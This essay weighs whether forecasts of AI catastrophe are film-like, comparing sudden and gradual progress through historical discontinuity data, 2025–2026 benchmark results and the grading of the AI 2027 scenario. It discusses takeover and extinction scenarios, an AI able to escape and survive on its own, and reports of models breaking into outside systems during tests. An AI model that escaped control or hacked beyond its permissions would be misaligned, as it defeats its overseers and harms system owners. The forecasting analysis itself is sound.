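A forecast can be shaped like a plot for several reasons. Its authors may have put story before evidence, as people with good-story bias do. They may have simplified a complicated forecast so that readers could follow it, or they may have good reasons to expect one decisive event. A reader can't tell which from the shape alone. But the shape does suggest checking the evidence for the turning point, because an author who needs one for the story may have put it in without support.

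Alexander's review is useful because his sense that the story was too dramatic led him to the parallel scaling technique, where he found a gap. The next question is how much of the forecast depends on that technique. A video version of the story, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, leaves it out. In the video, Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, like a larger version of a present-day language model. According to AI in Context, the video was meant to show that the danger might not require any major breakthrough.

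Their version is also invented, so it isn't evidence that the danger is real. But it does show that the outcome doesn't logically depend on the technique. Refuting parallel scaling therefore wouldn't show that superintelligence could not harm anyone, and a critic of the video has to find a different weak step.

Lee's suspicion also led him to a testable idea, that AI takes over its own design at one moment. Meta's paper counts against that idea whether or not the idea resembles a film. If the paper had described one engineer letting one model rewrite itself overnight, the idea would have resembled a film just as much, but Lee's conclusion would have been wrong.

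### Ten ordinary steps

Readers who look only for dramatic steps will overestimate the plausibility of scenarios that have none. Suppose that a gradual scenario has ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. A sudden scenario with one doubtful step at 40 per cent and three others at 95 per cent has almost the same chance, 34 per cent. Readers will probably object to the doubtful step in the sudden scenario but accept the whole gradual one, because none of its steps seems unlikely on its own.

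The 35 per cent is the chance of that exact chain of events, and other chains may lead to the same result. If an alternative works half the time when a step fails, each step is effectively 95 per cent likely, and the chance of reaching the end rises to 60 per cent. Critics of AI warnings also rely on long chains. Alexander describes an argument that getting smarter-than-human AI, spreading it through the economy and letting it overtake people could each take so long that the danger is a century away. He replies that it is hard to choose probabilities that leave less than a 5 to 10 per cent chance of disaster within ten years, though he doesn't show the calculation.

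Authors can also make a scenario too ordinary by choosing the most likely event every time. Eli Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* team, gave an example in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. If each month has a 3 per cent chance of a very strange event, the best guess for any single month is that none will happen. But a scenario that follows this guess every month for three years has no strange events, and the chance of that is only 33 per cent. Lifland thought his team should probably have included more surprises, although critics would then have singled them out. Yudkowsky and Soares slowed their story down for a similar reason. Readers' distrust of film plots can therefore lead authors to describe calmer futures than they expect.

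A gradual scenario may also lead readers to an ending they would reject if they heard it first. *AI 2027* starts with ordering a burrito and, in the worse of its two endings, reaches a world in which AI controls nearly everything by 2030 and kills almost everyone. Few months in the scenario are much stranger than the month before. Someone who finds the ending absurd but every step reasonable is being inconsistent, unless they can name a step that would fail or show that many small doubts add up. Someone who has accepted each step may have overlooked that the probabilities multiply, so the whole scenario can be unlikely even if each step is likely given the ones before it.

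### Speed, mechanism and destination

Someone who expects gradual progress can say "that's a film plot" about three different claims. The first is about how quickly and abruptly AI goes from weaker than people to far stronger. The second is about the mechanism, such as parallel scaling or a machine that redesigns itself. The third is about the outcome, which might be superintelligence, the loss of human control or extinction. A reason to reject one claim may not apply to the others.

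Lee uses films against gradual forecasts as well as sudden ones. The writers Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks described futures in which people create billions of AI systems for many kinds of work and slowly lose control of them. Those futures have no decisive moment and no single machine, but Lee objects that the AIs in them have personalities and ambitions, like C-3PO or HAL. In 2024 he could point out that a self-driving taxi's software forgot everything after each ride and that ChatGPT started afresh with each conversation. This evidence is weaker now that companies sell AI agents that work on a task by themselves for long periods. It still concerns the mechanism in these forecasts, so if Lee is right, their fault has nothing to do with how fast AI improves.

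The table shows how four of the positions discussed here combine the claims.

| | Speed | Mechanism | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Gradual | AI helps large human teams to build better AI | Doubts that AI will take over |
| Alexander | Gradual, over several years | Many competing AIs, without Sable's new technique | Catastrophe possible, at less than 25 per cent |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Probably abrupt | Many possible routes | Extinction if anyone builds superintelligence |
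| Lifland | Gradual but probably fast | AI takes over AI research | Loss of control possible, extinction less certain |

Lifland judges the claims in his scenario separately. His middle estimate for the time between AI that automates coding and superintelligence is now two years, but he thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that it will take more than ten. He also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at below 50 per cent, because keeping people alive would take very little of its resources. Showing that his scenario moves too fast therefore does not answer his worry about losing control, and someone can share that worry without accepting the deaths at the end of the scenario.

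Someone can reject a sudden leap in AI and still expect the next few years to be eventful. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano summed up his view as "slower takeoff means faster progress". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff is gradual, powerful intermediate systems arrive before superintelligence, so AI starts to change the world earlier than it would if takeoff were sudden.

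The speed of AI progress may still affect the outcome, and the book's critics and defenders disagree about how much. In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review in *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier complained that the book gives a fast takeoff only two sentences in its introduction, although its conclusion depends on AI improving that quickly. She argued that if progress is continuous, researchers can learn from weaker AI and will have more than one attempt at making AI safe. She also worries about superintelligent AI, but she sees no basis for being certain of disaster unless progress is radically discontinuous.

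Harms replied that continuous progress can still be very fast, as it is in *AI 2027*, and that even slow progress would not give people a second try at the case that matters. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid that people have one chance to deflect. Engineers know a great deal about spacecraft, which helps, but if they miss, everyone dies. Collier agreed that she had put her point too strongly, but maintained that the Sable story makes sense only if there is a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI with general human abilities and the systems before it.

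Practice on weaker AI can make a failure with superintelligence less likely, which is enough for Collier's case against certainty, though Harms is right that practice doesn't make such a failure reversible. Suppose someone gives sudden progress a 20 per cent chance and gradual progress 80 per cent, and thinks catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance if progress is sudden and 10 per cent if it is gradual. The total risk is 10 per cent from sudden progress plus 8 per cent from gradual progress, or 18 per cent. If this person becomes convinced that sudden progress happens only in films, their estimate falls to 10 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is almost certain in both cases, so ruling out sudden progress would barely change their estimate.

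## Sudden and gradual change in the record of technology and AI

The argument that AI is less dangerous because sudden progress happens only in films rests on a claim about history that researchers have checked. AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI is likely to develop, spent several years looking for jumps in past technological trends. A writer for Discover magazine introduced this search by explaining that a steady rise in AI could give societies time to adapt, while the sudden appearance of something like Skynet could cause huge problems.

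### Jumps in 38 trends

A **discontinuity** is a jump on a measured trend equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump equals 95 years of progress at that rate.

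AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends and reports 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Of these, 39 represented at least 100 years of progress. In 25 of the 39, the earlier trend was too patchy or irregular to predict confidently what should have come next. The other 14 were clear breaks from the earlier trend. Ten events caused these 14 jumps, since some events affected more than one trend.

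The ten events show that sudden jumps happen outside fiction. They were the building of the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop Atlantic flight, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the George Washington Bridge, the atomic bomb, the first intercontinental missile and a new superconductor.

The study can't show how often sudden jumps happen, because the researchers went looking for them. They asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, searched for graphs with abrupt rises, and offered $50 to $500 for strong cases. Twelve of the 38 trends (32 per cent) had a large, clear jump, but AI Impacts treats that figure as a loose upper limit on the share of similar trends with such jumps.

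Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that a trend had a large, clear jump about once in a thousand years on average, but that such jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress. These two averages would lead to very different forecasts. The first is low partly because some trends include thousands of years in which very little happened. Someone who expects AI to improve enormously within a decade should probably start nearer the second figure, then reduce it because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to jump.

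### The atomic bomb in years

Engineers can compare explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of each. On this scale, explosives improved from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly 1,100 years, which is two doublings at 550 years each. The first atomic bombs scored about 4,500. That increase is just over eleven doublings, which would have taken about 6,100 years at the old rate. Grace (2015) gave a similar estimate. Older explosives had in fact doubled slightly less than twice, so the old rate was slower and the jump was bigger. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the old rate.

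This calculation assumes that explosives improve by doubling. If they had gained the same amount every century instead, the bomb would have been more than three million years ahead. The jump is enormous on either assumption, but in some other cases, whether there was much of a jump depends on the curve chosen. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of the usual kind of trend. But the navy's largest ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and extending that acceleration gives a jump of only 11 or 13 years.

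At first, atomic bombs were also no cheaper than the TNT they could replace. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton around 1920. By AI Impacts' rough estimate, each additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including a share of the cost of the Manhattan Project's factories. These figures are weak evidence because they compare whole bombs with bare explosive, but they show no sign of a jump in explosive power per dollar. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* tentatively estimates that the bomb took about four years to build and another four to substantially overtake conventional explosives.

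People who compare AI to the bomb often have something other than the 7,000-year jump in mind. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that Yudkowsky's comparison is with the threshold at which a single pile of uranium becomes reactive. The 7,000-year jump happened because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, so it is not evidence that an AI would behave like the pile.

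### Steady trends that cross a threshold

Some sudden jumps came from fairly steady trends. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could reach about 30 miles an hour, about the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Aircraft then flew faster and further as engineers improved them, but none could compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When Alcock and Brown managed this in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so sixteen years of improvement in aircraft speed appeared in the Atlantic record all at once.

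The intercontinental missile is a stricter case. Its engines burn for only a small part of the journey, so it has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. The first one that could do so was bound to beat the aircraft speed record by a wide margin. Grace thinks someone who had watched rocket speeds rise could have predicted this jump. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to cross a similar threshold. The history of flight makes their reasoning worth taking seriously, but it can't show that intelligence has such a threshold.

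How dramatic an invention seems is a poor guide to whether it caused a jump. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin caused at most a moderate jump in the amount of cotton a worker could clean. The ceramic superconductor would seem undramatic in a film, but it loses its electrical resistance at a much higher temperature than theory seemed to allow.

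Lone heroes sometimes exist outside fiction too. Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay an Atlantic telegraph cable, put in his own money and kept founding companies after the early failures. Grace thinks his persistence may have brought fast transatlantic messages years earlier, although he still needed ships and crews.

Two of the 38 trends were about AI, and neither jumped ahead by ten years or more. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the famous 2012 image-recognition program, was a few years ahead of its predecessors, and the contest it won had only two years of earlier results.

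### AI results in 2025 and 2026

Recent AI results look much less smooth. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals an AI has to work out for itself. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50 per cent, according to Buntz (2026) in *Research & Development World*. In May, two newer models scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

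The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of July, about four times the previous record. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 per cent in November, a result that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

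A yearly chart would show one leap from almost nothing to 70 per cent. A monthly chart would show a record of 7 or 8 per cent, then 30, 63 and 70. The step to 30 per cent roughly quadrupled the record, but no single system made the whole climb, and the lead passed between companies. A smaller group, Tufa Labs, won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, and Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that all the winning programs are open source and can run offline. These results don't resemble the stories of Skynet and Sable, in which one system leaves every rival far behind.

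AI Impacts' method can't convert this rise into years, because it divides an improvement by the earlier rate of progress. The scores did not rise at all in the first two months, so that rate was zero and any improvement would equal an infinite number of years of progress.

Mathematics provides better material for the conversion. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the forum writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for one year was four. At the earlier average rate, 32 solutions would therefore have taken more than 34 years. Subtracting the half-year they actually took leaves a jump of over 33 years, which AI Impacts would class as moderate. Scores on a hard mathematics test rose steeply too. On the top tier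 of FrontierMath, which the research group Epoch AI runs, the best score was about 5 per cent at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

Other measures moved steadily over the same period. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. The share of American businesses using AI has risen gradually to a quarter, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

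The contrast fits a pattern that Grace noticed in the older trends, where measures of a single feature, such as the size of a ship, jumped more often than measures of how well a technology did its main job. Skill at puzzle games is a narrow feature of an AI system, whereas a firm that adopts AI has to consider its cost, its reliability and whether the staff can use it. People can use accurate figures to describe AI progress as sudden, by citing the games, or as gradual, by citing the firms.

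### Tests with a floor and a ceiling

A test score can jump while the ability behind it improves smoothly. This could happen on a test of 20-step puzzles, where a single mistake ruins the puzzle, if each new AI system makes half as many mistakes per step as the one before.

| Chance of getting one step right | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 97.5% | 60% |
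| 98.75% | 78% |

The second system is a great improvement on the first, but both score close to zero because the test has a floor. The next three systems improve by the same factor each time, but appear to improve much faster. The test also has a ceiling near 100 per cent, so later improvements will barely raise the score. The scores in the table are invented. They resemble recent scores on ARC-AGI-3, but they don't prove that the real systems improved smoothly.

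People who design tests usually want problems that current systems can't solve, so scores on new tests tend to start low. On any test that AI eventually masters, scores will then rise steeply at some point. A steep rise is weak evidence of sudden progress, because it would appear whether AI's abilities improved suddenly or gradually.

A change in the testing software can also make scores jump, even if the model stays the same. The programs around a model, often called a harness, control which tools it can use and what it remembers between requests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense long sessions. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the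 cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, so its earlier low score did not mean that it reasoned badly.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a similar adapter and 62.7 per cent on the standard setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to OpenAI using the higher figure to declare an era of artificial general intelligence. A chart that put one company's standard score beside another's adapted score would make a difference in setup look like a leap in the models' ability.

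However, real work has floors too. If a job takes 20 correct steps, an AI that completes 1 per cent of attempts is useless for it, and one that completes 78 per cent may be worth using. The economic effect would then be abrupt even though the number of mistakes had fallen smoothly, much as aircraft had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly all the way across.

### Lee's forecasts two years on

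When Lee objected to film-like forecasts in 2024, he also predicted that AI would take over most of the coding for new models with no clear moment of handover. So far he has been right. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and it got there gradually, with each new model writing somewhat more.

AI's share of the code doesn't measure how much time it saves. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimate is that AI makes coding only twice as fast. Anthropic staff estimated an average speedup of four times in April, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier, but Kokotajlo thinks they probably overestimate. The testing organisation METR measured a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but considered this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an earlier METR trial, AI tools slowed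 programmers down.

Kokotajlo also estimates how long a full handover of coding to AI would take at the current pace. He defines it as the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, and thinks this will happen when coding is about 20 times faster. The gain over working without AI is 1 at twice the old speed and 19 at 20 times. If the gain doubles every five months, going from 1 to 19 takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. The handover would then come in spring 2028, without a sudden jump in speed.

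Lee's other prediction has held up less well. He imagined a science chatbot telling its user that an experiment would go faster if they broke into someone else's data centre, and saw "no reason" to give the chatbot the power to break in. In 2026, models from several companies broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic reported on the incidents involving its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. These were security tests, and Lee was discussing what a scientist would sensibly permit, so they don't contradict him directly. But he assumed that a model would have this power only if someone had a reason to give it. Hacking skill seems to come with skill at writing code, and an agent that can run its own code and reach the internet already has most of what it needs to break into other systems.

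### Grading *AI 2027*

Because *AI 2027* gives dates, people can compare it with events as they happen. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) put reality about a month behind the scenario in September 2025. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by two of the scenario's writers, estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace and judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on schedule. By August, Lifland and colleagues had raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent.

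These percentages average very different results. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5. OpenAI's yearly revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, more than the predicted $18 billion. The average also depends on how the graders group the predictions. In February, averaging by category gave 58 to 66 per cent, while averaging all 15 predictions separately gave 75, because seven were about computing power and most of those had done well.

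The lowest score was for how much AI speeds up research. One of the graders said in a discussion on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. Measured from that lower starting point, progress looked slow.

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), which has no connection to the scenario's writers, reached a similar overall verdict. In April it classed 27 of the 53 predictions it follows as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. The other 22 were only beginning to show signs of coming true or were too early to test. It also noted that predictions about AI's abilities were mostly running late, while several about security risks had come early.

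The same event can look early or late depending on which sentence of the story it is matched to. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. The tracker matched this to Agent-2, a model from early 2027 in the scenario, and called it about a year early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) matched it to a remark that Agent-1, a model from late 2025, was a good hacker, which would make it a few months late. FutureSearch's forecaster also thought Mythos had not reached the level of Agent-2, which might be able to escape and survive by itself. The forecaster admitted that a story is hard to grade because nobody can measure how many of its details were right. FutureSearch had helped with the scenario's original timeline forecasts, and after this comparison it moved its own date for superhuman coders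 from 2032 to 2031.

Some of the scenario's wrong predictions matter more to the argument about sudden progress than its average pace does. In the scenario, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In February the writers judged the real lead among the top American companies to be two months at most. They had also expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but as of August they had seen no sign of it. A close race makes it harder for one system to get far ahead of the others, though a breakthrough that one company kept secret could still put its system far ahead.

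### AI that improves AI

The gradings so far cover only the period of ordinary progress in *AI 2027*. The scenario's fastest progress comes in 2027, after AI has taken over most of the research, so a good score for 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence about what follows. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. AI Futures Project expected this period to start and finish even later, because computing power and the research workforce will probably grow more slowly.

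The older record can't fill this gap, because none of the ships, bridges or explosives that AI Impacts studied designed its own successor. Neither did the chess programs or AlexNet, so their smooth progress shows only what happens when people make the improvements. Current models do help build the next ones, but if they only double the speed of coding, people still largely determine how fast AI improves.

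The two sides also expect similar results at this stage. Lee predicts that each generation of AI will make the next a little easier to build. Lifland and colleagues expect steady doubling for some time, with faster progress only as AI comes close to replacing human programmers. Steady doubling in 2026 is therefore about as likely on one view as on the other, so observing it should hardly change anyone's mind.

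For the later stage, forecasters have to rely on models, which they are still changing. Lifland and colleagues' forecast became slower when they added the time a company needs to retrain its AI whenever it finds a better method. Halstead allows a 25 per cent chance that other delays nobody has thought of yet will make the step from automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts take at least six months. Lifland adjusts toward a faster forecast, because the model does not include AI's ability to speed up chip design and production.

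A laboratory where AI did nearly all the research could show whether AI progress would be sudden or gradual. Progress would remain gradual if experiments and retraining still took months, however clever the AI was, but each generation might arrive faster than the last if AI could shorten those steps too. No laboratory has yet automated enough of its research to show which would happen.
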